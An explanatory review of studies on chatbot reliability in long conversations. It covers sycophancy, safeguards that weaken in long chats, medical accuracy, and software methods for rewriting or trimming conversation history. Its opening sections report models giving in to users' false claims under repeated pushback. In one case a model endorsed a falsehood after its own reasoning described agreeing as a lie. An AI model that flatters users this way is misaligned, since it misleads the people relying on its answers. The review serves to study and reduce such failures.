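Models also give in when users argue with them. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sincerely holds a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. This user objected to each correction with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how many of 100 such beliefs each model had endorsed by a given turn, including the few it failed to correct in its first reply.

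| Model | No correction in first reply | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 |

The results show that models can abandon a correct answer, although few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50 to 89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, agreed about the weight sensors at turn 12 after describing agreement as a lie in its reasoning. Asking the question again without the argument therefore has a good chance of recovering the correct answer.

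When a chatbot changes its answer because a user disagrees, it often does so after the first objection. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients disagreed with a diagnosis three times without adding any medical facts. Claude Sonnet 5 made 70.5% of its changes to the leading diagnosis after the first objection, and the share was at least 70% for every other model except Gemma-3-27B. A user's disagreement with the model is therefore a better warning sign than the length of the chat.

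Models also give in more often to users who claim expertise. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time. When the false claim was already in the first message, they endorsed it 2.5% of the time. After a challenge, the rate was 9.0% for users who said they were physicians and 5.1% for laypeople. *ROUNDS* also found that misleading advice lowered accuracy more when it appeared to come from a clinician. Someone who writes "my doctor thinks it's an allergy" may therefore mistake a chatbot's repetition of the doctor's view for an independent second opinion.

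Newer models have the same weakness. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five-exchange conversations with simulated users who pressed for a particular answer. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27% of conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that another model had failed, so these are not everyday rates. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, compared with 80% if they had been spread evenly over the five replies.

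An instruction to put accuracy first, which Pulipaka and colleagues added to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), reduced the rates to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made the replies colder. Users could add a similar instruction to a chatbot's custom instructions, but the study didn't test that.

University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes an experiment with seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers repeated false statements during long conversations and argued with the models increasingly forcefully. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models accepted a statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so the answer a user got depended on when they stopped.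 DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

### Safeguards in long chats

Chatbots also have safeguards, such as training and filters meant to prevent dangerous replies. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

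A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls. After an update to GPT-5, the company said the model was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

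OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further change that lets ChatGPT keep short notes about earlier signs of serious danger for a limited time and use them in later chats. In its own tests of long conversations, OpenAI measured a 50% improvement in safe replies about suicide and self-harm and a 16% improvement where someone might harm others. It didn't publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the safeguards still fail.

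A new chat contains no trace of earlier warning signs, a drawback the notes address. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't protect against bad advice on medicines, contracts or pensions. Someone in a crisis should contact a crisis line or a person they trust rather than depend on a chatbot, even in a short conversation.

### Errors that a short chat has too

A model can also be wrong when it has all the facts and nobody has argued with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at the University of Oxford that measured this. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

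When GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ received a whole scenario in one message, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. GPT-4o chose the right course most often, in 64.7% of cases. A long chat can't explain these mistakes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The main part of the study involved 1,298 people in the UK. Some discussed their scenario with one of the models, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. With each of the three models, participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

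Chatbots are less likely to make factual errors on subjects that people have written about extensively. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, all the models rejected all eleven myths, even when the user claimed to believe them. In the Arizona study, all seven models were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. An answer about a rare drug interaction or a local tax rule therefore needs more checking than one about whether vaccines cause autism.

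### What each check can catch

Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is the easiest way to check an answer, but also one of the worst. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, researchers challenged models' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. GPT-4o changed 41 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 18 mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 mistakes. In the Arizona study, four models corrected every error when given a second chance, but a model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would also do well on that measure. To rule that out, a test must challenge correct answers too.

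Four other checks are more useful. None of these studies compared them directly, so the table is based on how each check works and on the evidence above.

| Check | Overlooked fact | Agreement with the user | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral, complete question in a new chat | Yes, if the new message includes the fact | Yes, if memory is off | Only by luck |
| Several separate runs of that question | Yes, if only some runs overlook it | Adds little | Yes, if only some runs contain it |
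| The primary source | Only if the user knows to look for it | Yes | Yes, if the source is current |
| A qualified person | Yes, often by asking | Yes, if they form their own view first | Usually |

**A neutral question** contains all the relevant facts but gives no hint of the answer the user hopes for. "I've always taken ibuprofen with my warfarin and it's been fine, so I can carry on, right?" invites agreement. A better version for a new chat, with memory turned off, would be:

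> A 70-year-old takes warfarin every day and has mild kidney disease. They want something for back pain that they can buy without a prescription. Which painkillers are suitable, which should they avoid, and why? What else would you need to know?

The message also leaves out what the old chat concluded. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when models first declined to choose a diagnosis and later switched, they accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at almost the same rate. So if the user includes a suspected answer, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

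**Several runs** means sending the same message in separate new chats. If the answers differ on an important point, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look further. In the Oxford study, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Either person might have noticed the problem by sending the message again in a new chat.

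Agreement between the answers proves much less, because a model may fail on the same question every time. A model that always answers the same four out of five questions correctly, and always gives the same wrong answer to the fifth, will give consistent answers on every run and still be wrong 20% of the time. Separate chats don't share context, but the model was trained on the same text and receives the same message, with the same information missing.

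Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, ten times for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. The average accuracy was 57.3%, or about 172 of 300 conversations, which is possible only if 10 to 12 of those 26 combinations were wrong every time. Unanimous results were therefore right only 54 to 62% of the time, about as often as a single run. GPT-4o made the final choice in every conversation, so some of the repeated errors may have been its own rather than the assistant's.

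**The primary source** is the document that settles the question, such as a medicine's package leaflet, the text of a law, the tax authority's guidance or the contract itself. A chatbot can help find it, but the user should read the relevant passage outside the chat. Pasting the text into an existing conversation is a weaker check. In Ping and colleagues' trials, models gave in to 6.3% of challenges when their instructions included the verified answer, compared with 7.8% when they did not.

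Sources have limits as well. A leaflet may include a warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but it won't help readers notice that they have forgotten to consider another medicine they take. The Oxford control group could consult any source, but most of its members still chose the wrong course of action.

A qualified person can notice missing facts, ask about them and, in medicine, examine the patient. But professionals can also trust a chatbot's answer too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians who assess skin conditions were more accurate with a model's help but also relied on it when it was wrong. Nobody had told them beforehand that some of its answers or citations would be incorrect. It is probably safer to mention the chatbot's answer to a doctor, lawyer or accountant only after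 they have given their own.

### When one message leaves out too much

A complete question is a good check only if the user knows what to include. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the participants' conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked, so the model would have missed them if the conversation had stopped after one message. In two cases, though, the model answered correctly at first and then added wrong suggestions when the participant gave more details.

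Asking questions clearly improves some models' diagnoses. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnosis from a written intake record with diagnosis in conversation, using 333 cases written by clinicians. The record gave the main complaint, its severity and duration, and the patient's history, medicines and allergies. In conversation, the model questioned a simulated patient and could order tests.

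| Model | Change in correct diagnoses when the model questioned the patient |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +12.9 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +8.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −34.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −46.2 points |

The two DeepSeek models both scored about 64% when they worked from the written record, so a good score on written cases didn't show whether a model could conduct an interview. The GPT models' gains may come partly from the test results, which the written record didn't include. In conversation, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but it asked all the necessary questions, ordered the required tests and met every other requirement in only 29.4%.

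Users can explore a problem in one chat, where the model's questions can help them work out what to include, and then send the complete message in another chat for an independent check. In the first chat, they can ask what a doctor or lawyer would want to know. They can leave the model's conclusions out of the second. A model may still fail to ask about something important, which is one reason to consult a professional when a mistake would be serious.

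Nobody should spend time on these steps when symptoms might be an emergency. Participants in all four groups of the Oxford study, with or without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care.

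## What builders should show the model at each turn

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns. As Barry and Hines explain, most chat software stores the transcript and resends all of it to the model with each new message. Developers can change what they send without retraining the model or asking users to do anything. At the fifth message of the snowball problem, for example, the model could receive any of the following.

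| What the software does | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Sends everything, the usual default | Five user messages and four replies |
| Repeats the user's requests | The same, but each user message restates all the earlier ones |
| Shortens the replies | Five user messages and four one-sentence summaries |
| Drops the replies | Five user messages |
| Rewrites the conversation | One complete problem |
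| Repairs one step | A list of recorded facts, after checking or removing a doubtful one |

### Repeating the user's requests

The smallest change is to repeat the user's earlier messages in each new one and keep the model's replies in the context. Laban and colleagues tested this on the four pass/fail tasks in their SNOWBALL setting, where each user message contained a new shard and all the earlier ones.

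| Model | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | FULL | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |

The paper says that SNOWBALL recovers 15–20% of the lost performance. That is right for GPT-4o but too low for GPT-4o-mini, and the average of the two is 25%. The paper's range better fits the improvement relative to the models' SHARDED scores, which was 23% and 10%, or about 17% on average.

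Most of the loss remained by either calculation. RECAP, which restated everything once at the end, recovered more, but a builder can't know in advance which of a user's messages will be the last. RECAP also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. SNOWBALL had no such statement, which may explain some of the difference.

SNOWBALL needs no extra model calls, but the context grows quickly. After eight messages it holds 36 copies of shards instead of eight. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *MT-OSC* that when a user asks for several separate things in one chat, the repeated text can make the model answer old requests again.

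Software can also leave the user's messages unchanged and label them. In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) score each user message for relevance at the last turn. Similarity in meaning to the goal makes up 60% of the score, shared words 20% and position 20%, with messages in the middle of the conversation scoring highest for position. Messages with an above-average score are labelled "CONFIRMED" and the rest "UNCERTAIN". Accuracy rose for all three models on all three tasks, by up to 37.7%.

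The paper's own example shows a weakness in the method. In a dance class of 20 students, 20% choose contemporary, 25% of the remainder choose jazz, and the rest choose hip-hop. The problem asks for the percentage who choose hip-hop (60%). The method labels both the question and the fact about the rest "UNCERTAIN", although nobody could solve the problem without them. It also acts only in the last turn, like RECAP, and developers have to describe the goal for each type of task in advance.

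### Shortening or dropping the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies cause much of the trouble, the software can send less of them back to the model. Huang and colleagues tested this on real chat logs about subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. They gave four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, five versions of each conversation's history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer from the full history.

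| History | What the model saw besides the latest message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All earlier messages and replies | – |
| Summarised | All earlier user messages and one sentence per reply | Often as good or better |
| Last exchange | The previous user message and its reply | Often as good |
| Replies dropped | All earlier user messages | Slightly worse |
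| Everything deleted | Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the last exchange used roughly an eighth of the context. They were enough partly because more than a third of user turns stand alone. The summaries also made answers about 25% shorter, because models with the full history tended to go over their earlier replies before addressing the new request. Producing the summaries takes one short model call per reply and reduces the text to process on every later turn.

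GPT-5's judgements agreed with human annotators' at least 90% of the time, but picking the better of two answers doesn't establish that either is correct. The replies in the history also came from the original logs, not from the models under test. When Huang and colleagues used the tested models' own replies instead, dropping those replies often made no difference to quality.

The researchers also trained a small program to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 needed its earlier replies. With it, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. That 13% saving is modest for a component that developers have to train and maintain.

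Summaries are much less useful once a conversation has gone wrong. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* tested them on 107 of the study's database tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 56.1% with the full history and between 47.7% and 53.3% with faithful summaries. None of 340 summaries identified a mistake by the model, so the mistakes passed into the shorter history. Plain summaries also did little for GPT-4o-mini in Liu and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues got better results, but in ordinary chats, where a turn seldom depends on getting every earlier detail right. Builders can therefore use summaries to save space in a conversation that is going well, but shouldn't expect them to fix one that has gone wrong.

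Dropping the replies altogether works in fewer cases, because the model may need information that appears only in them. The same paper reports testing this on a customer-service agent that used diagnostic tools to solve telephone faults. All 170 scored runs across three models failed. The results of the agent's tests existed only in its own turns, so it kept repeating the tests until it ran out of steps.

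### Rewriting the conversation as one request

The most thorough way to remove old guesses is to replace the whole conversation with a single complete request. Methods differ in what the rewriting model receives and when it runs.

Liu and colleagues use a model they call a mediator to rewrite the conversation as a complete request in the user's voice. The mediator follows rules learned from earlier failures, and the assistant answers the rewritten request instead of the original messages.

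| Model | Request in pieces | Rewritten request | Complete instruction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

The improvement was largest on the Actions task, at 40 to 46 points. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system, Mem0, which stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant, and the model scored only 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting was not the main problem.

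The mediator adds a model call before every reply, so the user waits longer. Its rules keep that call fairly short. Replacing the rules in the prompt with the example conversations gave similar accuracy but used 3.6 times as many tokens. The rules came from only five examples per task, but each example included the complete instruction, which a real product wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues suggest using logs in which a user eventually found a wording that worked, but they didn't test this.

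#### What the rewriting model should see

The mediator reads the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, which may be a mistake. *Agentic Context Management* introduces a method called AC3, in which a helper model first describes the task using only the user's messages, then checks the assistant's work against that description. If the helper finds a problem, the version called Reset replaces the conversation with the description, any work the helper judged correct, and the user's latest message.

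The AC3 researchers tested whether hiding the replies mattered by letting the helper read them while it wrote the description. In this test, the software added the helper's analysis to the conversation instead of replacing the conversation with it.

| Task | No helper | Helper sees only the user's messages | Helper also sees the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Code | 16% | 53% | 11% |
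| Database | 4% | 32% | 8% |

On maths and code, a helper that saw the model's replies gave worse results than no helper. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. These results come from single runs on small sets of problems that the model usually failed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Liu and colleagues' mediator also saw the replies and still helped, perhaps because it was better at following its instruction to ignore them. But hiding the replies is easy in software and doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

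Reset also worked on problems the researchers had not selected for difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 83% to 92% on code and from 56.1% to 75.7% on databases, where it reached 69.2% when the software only dropped the replies. The gains on maths are less convincing. In a larger test with three other models, nearly half of the helper's maths outputs already contained the answer, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers excluded those outputs.

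How well this works depends on how much of the necessary information is in the user's messages. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores on three kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Full history | Replies dropped | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task in pieces | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Maths and code with natural follow-ups | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Telephone faults, with tools | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

In the first row, the user's messages contain the whole task. In the second, parts of the model's earlier work may matter. The differences there are at most three problems out of 40. In the third, the researchers used a more cautious form of Reset, and no edit did better than the full history for any of the three models. The cautious form scored 7 to 12 points lower, which could be due to chance.

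Reset removes useful material along with the bad. It kept only five of the 66 passages the researchers tracked from the model's replies, and none of the useful ones. A user who asked for changes to the second paragraph of a draft would get a poor result if the draft were gone. Software that uses Reset should store drafts, files and tool results separately and put them back into the new context.

#### Rewriting only when the model seems uncertain

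*ERGO* saves some of the cost by rewriting only when the model's uncertainty jumps. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one next word is much more likely than the others and high when many are about equally likely:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

Here, $P_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to $v$ as the next piece of text at position $i$. If two words each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. The software averages the entropy over the whole reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages as one request and answers it in a fresh context. The conversation then continues in that context.

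On five tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with this method, compared with 51.4 in SHARDED and 79.2 with all the shards in one message. But the resets were too rare to explain such a large gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 shards, and a question had about six, so at most about one question in eight had a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, the average would have risen by only 12 points, not 24. The same problem affects the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. The researchers reused the SHARDED scores from the original study, so some other difference between the experiments probably accounts for part of the improvement.

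A smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B is more reliable, because the researchers ran every kind of reset themselves. On the Actions task, resetting when uncertainty jumped raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resetting every five shards and 4.5 for resetting at random. Resetting on uncertainty also needed the fewest resets. So the timing of resets seems to matter, though the test had only 50 questions per task.

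The AC3 researchers tried ERGO on hard problems with GPT-5-mini. It raised the score from 60% to 80% on maths and from 16% to 44% on code, but dropping all the replies instead raised the scores to 85% and 74%. Each reset also takes two extra model calls, and the software needs access to the model's word probabilities. OpenAI's programming interface gave the researchers only the 20 most likely options at each position, which made the measurement less accurate.

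#### Condensing the history in the background

Singh and colleagues' method, MT-OSC, runs while the user is reading and typing. After four turns, another model condenses them into one short exchange. From the sixth turn on, the assistant sees that exchange plus the full text of the latest turns. The condensing model works from examples that show when to keep the user's exact words, when to combine messages and when to leave something out. A simple check stops the condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies keep returning to the same material. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on the tasks scored by accuracy.

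| Task | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, condensed | Average tokens of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 → 124 |
| Math | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 → 354 |
| Code | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 → 272 |
| Database | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 → 104 |
| Recalling earlier details | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 → 562 |

Across all ten datasets, the change in performance was not statistically significant. In the database row, accuracy rose by 2.5 points although the history had hardly changed, which shows how much scores can move by chance. The method did reduce token use by 19 to 72% wherever it intervened. Singh and colleagues estimate that removing 1,800 tokens makes a reply start about a second sooner.

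This makes MT-OSC a way to cut costs without losing much accuracy, but its paper overstates the benefit by presenting it as a cure for models getting lost in conversations. Condensing takes effect from the sixth turn, whereas many of the study's conversations went wrong within five messages. When the AC3 researchers rebuilt the method and ran it on 107 database conversations, it changed the history in only six. Making it act after two turns lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 47.7%.

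The examples and the check seem to matter. A plain summary prompt did worse because it often left out the user's instructions. Without the check, the score for table captions fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Condensing helped more when the researchers added off-topic messages, with gains of up to seven points.

Barry and Hines's prototype lets users request an edit of the whole transcript. In their three sample tasks, this cut the average conversation from 581 tokens to 238. But the model has to write out the entire transcript again each time, so long conversations become slow and expensive to edit. An editable history also makes it harder to find out later why a model gave a particular answer, so builders who rewrite conversations by any method should log the original.

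### Repairing only the faulty step

Rewriting everything is wasteful when the assistant has misunderstood just one thing. Morosini and colleagues developed Loci, a method that looks for the misunderstanding and leaves the rest unchanged. It works with assistants that record each of the user's answers as a requirement and use it to narrow a list of options.

In the paper's example, an assistant asks a traveller when they want to leave. The traveller answers, "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records the opposite and removes every flight from 6 p.m. onwards. It then proposes an afternoon flight. When the traveller rejects it, the assistant can tell that something is wrong but not what the mistake was.

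Loci gives each recorded requirement a score, which is the probability that it has excluded the option the user wants:

$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

Here, $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants flight $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the flight meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so only the flights that a requirement rules out count towards its score.

Suppose the assistant has also recorded, correctly, that the flight must be direct and cost less than $300. Three flights remain besides the rejected one: direct flights at 7 p.m. and 8 p.m. for under $300, and a cheap 2 p.m. flight with one stop. Each breaks one recorded requirement, so without further information they are equally likely. The requirement to leave before 6 p.m. rules out two of the three, so it scores 67%. The requirement for a direct flight scores 33%, and the price limit scores 0%.

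The software then takes the requirement with the highest score and compares it with two thresholds. If these were 30% and 80%, the rule would be:

- **Keep**, below 30%: leave all the requirements in place and continue.
- **Verify**, from 30% to 80%: ask the user whether the requirement is right, and remove it if it isn't.
- **Remove**, at 80% or above: delete the requirement without asking.

Because the departure time scores 67%, the assistant asks whether the traveller wants to leave before 6 p.m. The traveller says no, so the assistant drops that requirement and both evening flights are available again. It still has the requirements that the flight be direct and cheap, which it would have had to ask about again after a restart. Without the one-stop flight, the departure time would score 100% and the assistant would drop the requirement without asking.

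Morosini and colleagues tested Loci in the guessing game described earlier, with Llama 3.1 8B asking the questions. The table shows how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the model needed after its first failure. In the best alternative to Loci, the model checked its earlier conclusions with the user, starting with the most recent.

| Subject | Best alternative | Loci | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
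| Animals | 19.7 | 10.6 | 46% |
| Food | 18.6 | 7.1 | 62% |
| Objects | 23.7 | 10.8 | 54% |
| Places | 18.7 | 4.0 | 79% |

The gain was smaller in the hotel searches, where Loci needed 2.6 steps, compared with 3.2 for a restart. Removing the suspect requirement every time worked even better there, probably because lost details were easy to ask for again. But in a test with 200 bird species, always removing it took an average of 217 steps, compared with about 21 when the software chose between the three actions. Builders should therefore set a high threshold for removal if the lost information would take many questions to recover.

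The researchers also asked Llama which of its conclusions was wrong. Using Loci's scores instead of Llama's answers reduced the resources needed for recovery by 41%. This fits the AC3 result, since in both cases a model with the faulty reasoning in its context was poor at evaluating it.

Loci needs a complete list of possible answers, such as a database of flights or hotels, so it can't handle a request for an essay. It also depends on the user wanting the same thing throughout. If the traveller had decided on an evening flight only after seeing the afternoon one, the software would look for a misunderstanding that never happened.

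### Long histories in agents

Developers already remove some of an agent's history because it fills the context quickly. According to Huang and colleagues, products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard tool output and reasoning or move them out of the context, and summarise early turns when the context is nearly full. Users can also clear or compact the history themselves.

These measures deal with length, so an agent that summarises only when it runs out of room can still have the multi-turn problem. But the telephone-fault tests suggest that aggressive editing is risky when an agent depends on tool results. A sensible default is to keep the full history while it fits comfortably, and to choose carefully what to remove when it doesn't.

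A summary for an agent should preserve what the agent would otherwise have to find out or do again. For a telephone fault, it might read:

> The customer is abroad until Friday and needs mobile data today. Roaming was off, and we switched it on at 10:05. Restarting the phone didn't help. The last speed test failed at 10:12. We haven't checked the data limit yet.

Every statement in the summary comes from the customer, a tool result or a completed action. The summary leaves out the agent's theories about the cause, which the agent could later treat as facts. It includes the restart because the agent might otherwise suggest one again. The summaries that helped in Şenol's record-keeping test were always correct, but an agent that writes its own can introduce errors, so the software should copy figures, names and test results directly from the tools whenever it can.

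### Keeping requirements in a file

Repeated summarising can gradually lose details that the user gave only once. Huang and colleagues describe a growing number of tools that keep such material in files outside the conversation, especially global constraints, bug fixes and tool output that would be hard to reproduce. The software can then include these files in every request, however often it shortens the rest of the history.

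This keeps the useful part of SNOWBALL, because the model always sees every requirement, but the context holds one current copy instead of accumulating old ones. When the user changes a requirement, the software should replace the old line, since Chen, Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes act on ideas the user has abandoned. The evidence from AC3 suggests updating the file from the user's messages alone. If the user accepts one of the agent's suggestions, the software can add that suggestion in full.

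None of these papers tested a requirements file on tasks that arrive in pieces. The closest evidence is Tack and colleagues' finding that restating the full request at every turn recovered much of the performance GPT-5.5 lost on database queries. Users can also open and correct a file, but if a line is wrong, the agent will follow it at every step until someone notices.

### Briefing sub-agents

Some agents hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model that starts with an empty context. This keeps the sub-agent's searches and failed attempts out of the main agent's history. But the sub-agent receives only what the main agent writes in its brief, much as a model in a new chat receives only what the user types.

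The papers above contain no tests of such briefs, so the advice here is an inference from the study's CONCAT setting and from AC3. The brief should be a complete request in one message. "Look into the export bug we discussed" would leave the sub-agent to guess nearly everything. A better version might read:

> Find out why the invoice export fails when a customer has no postcode. The code is in the "export" folder, and the test "missing_postcode" reproduces the fault. The user wants the file format to stay the same because their accounting software reads it. Don't edit anything. Report the cause, the lines responsible and the output of any test you ran, and list anything you had to assume.

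The user's file format requirement belongs in the brief even though it isn't part of the bug, because it rules out some possible explanations and fixes. The software can copy such requirements from the file that contains them instead of relying on the main agent to include them.

The other information a sub-agent needs depends on its job. One that continues existing work needs the current files, the relevant tool results and a list of actions already taken. One that checks the work should get the user's requirements and the finished result, but not the main agent's explanation of why the result is correct. In AC3, the helper wrote a much better description of the task when the software hid the assistant's replies.

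The sub-agent's report becomes part of the main agent's context, so a wrong guess in the report can persist into later steps. Asking the sub-agent for test output and a separate list of assumptions makes wrong guesses easier to catch. The software can also save the full record of the sub-agent's work to a file, so the main agent can look up details without keeping the whole record in its context.

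## When an assistant or agent should ask before it answers or acts

When a request is incomplete, an assistant can ask for what is missing, give an answer that it marks as provisional, or guess and present the result as finished. Laban and colleagues divided replies more finely in their simulation, into seven types taken from earlier research on incomplete requests. The table gives an invented example of each type, in reply to the opening message of the snowball problem, where the user asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready.

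| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Clarification | "How many snowballs does he want?" |
| Interrogation | "How many does he want, how fast does he make them, and is anyone helping?" |
| Hedging | "If he wants 20, perhaps an hour. If he wants 100, most of the day." |
| Discussion | "That depends on his speed and on how many he needs." |
| Refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Missing | (an empty reply) |
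| Answer attempt | "He'll be ready in 30 minutes." |

The simulated user sent at most one shard per turn, so a model gained little by asking for everything at once. Asking helped mainly because the model didn't fill the conversation with guesses while it waited.

### Telling the model what to expect

Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt to warn it that the user might not provide everything at once and that "you can ask for clarifications if needed".

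| Task | No hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| Database | 42.3 | 45.2 |
| Math | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Actions | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.2 |

The average rose by about one point, so permission to ask wasn't enough to fix the problem for GPT-4o. The study notes that the hint changed the model's behaviour but doesn't report how often it asked, so the result doesn't show that questions are useless or that a firmer instruction would fail.

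*Found in Conversation* tests firmer measures with five small models on the maths task. An instruction to wait until the user had stated every necessary value raised Phi-4's score from 61.2 to 67.9 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.7 to 31.3. In another version, GPT-4o-mini decided at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, and all five scores fell by 8 to 19 points. When Llama 3.1 8B made that decision itself, it scored 4.4.

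A likely reason is that the models waited too long. Even without these measures, in 5 to 22% of conversations they did not attempt an answer after the last shard. A builder who tells a model to hold back should also check that it answers once it has all the information.

### Agents that can ask for missing information

Coding agents provide a better test of whether asking helps, because a question can get them information they would otherwise never receive. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reduce 500 reports of real software faults each to a vague summary. Agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

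The agents almost never asked questions unless the researchers told them to. When they had to ask, all six models fixed more faults than they had from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

The researchers then gave agents either the full report or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. The mild prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said questions were critical to success.

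| Model | Mild: asked needlessly | Mild: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4 ask at the right times, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Builders therefore need to test an instruction like this on the model they use, with both complete and incomplete requests.

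Asking more questions didn't necessarily bring in more information. When required to ask, Qwen asked about six questions per task, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's four, but got only slightly more information. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

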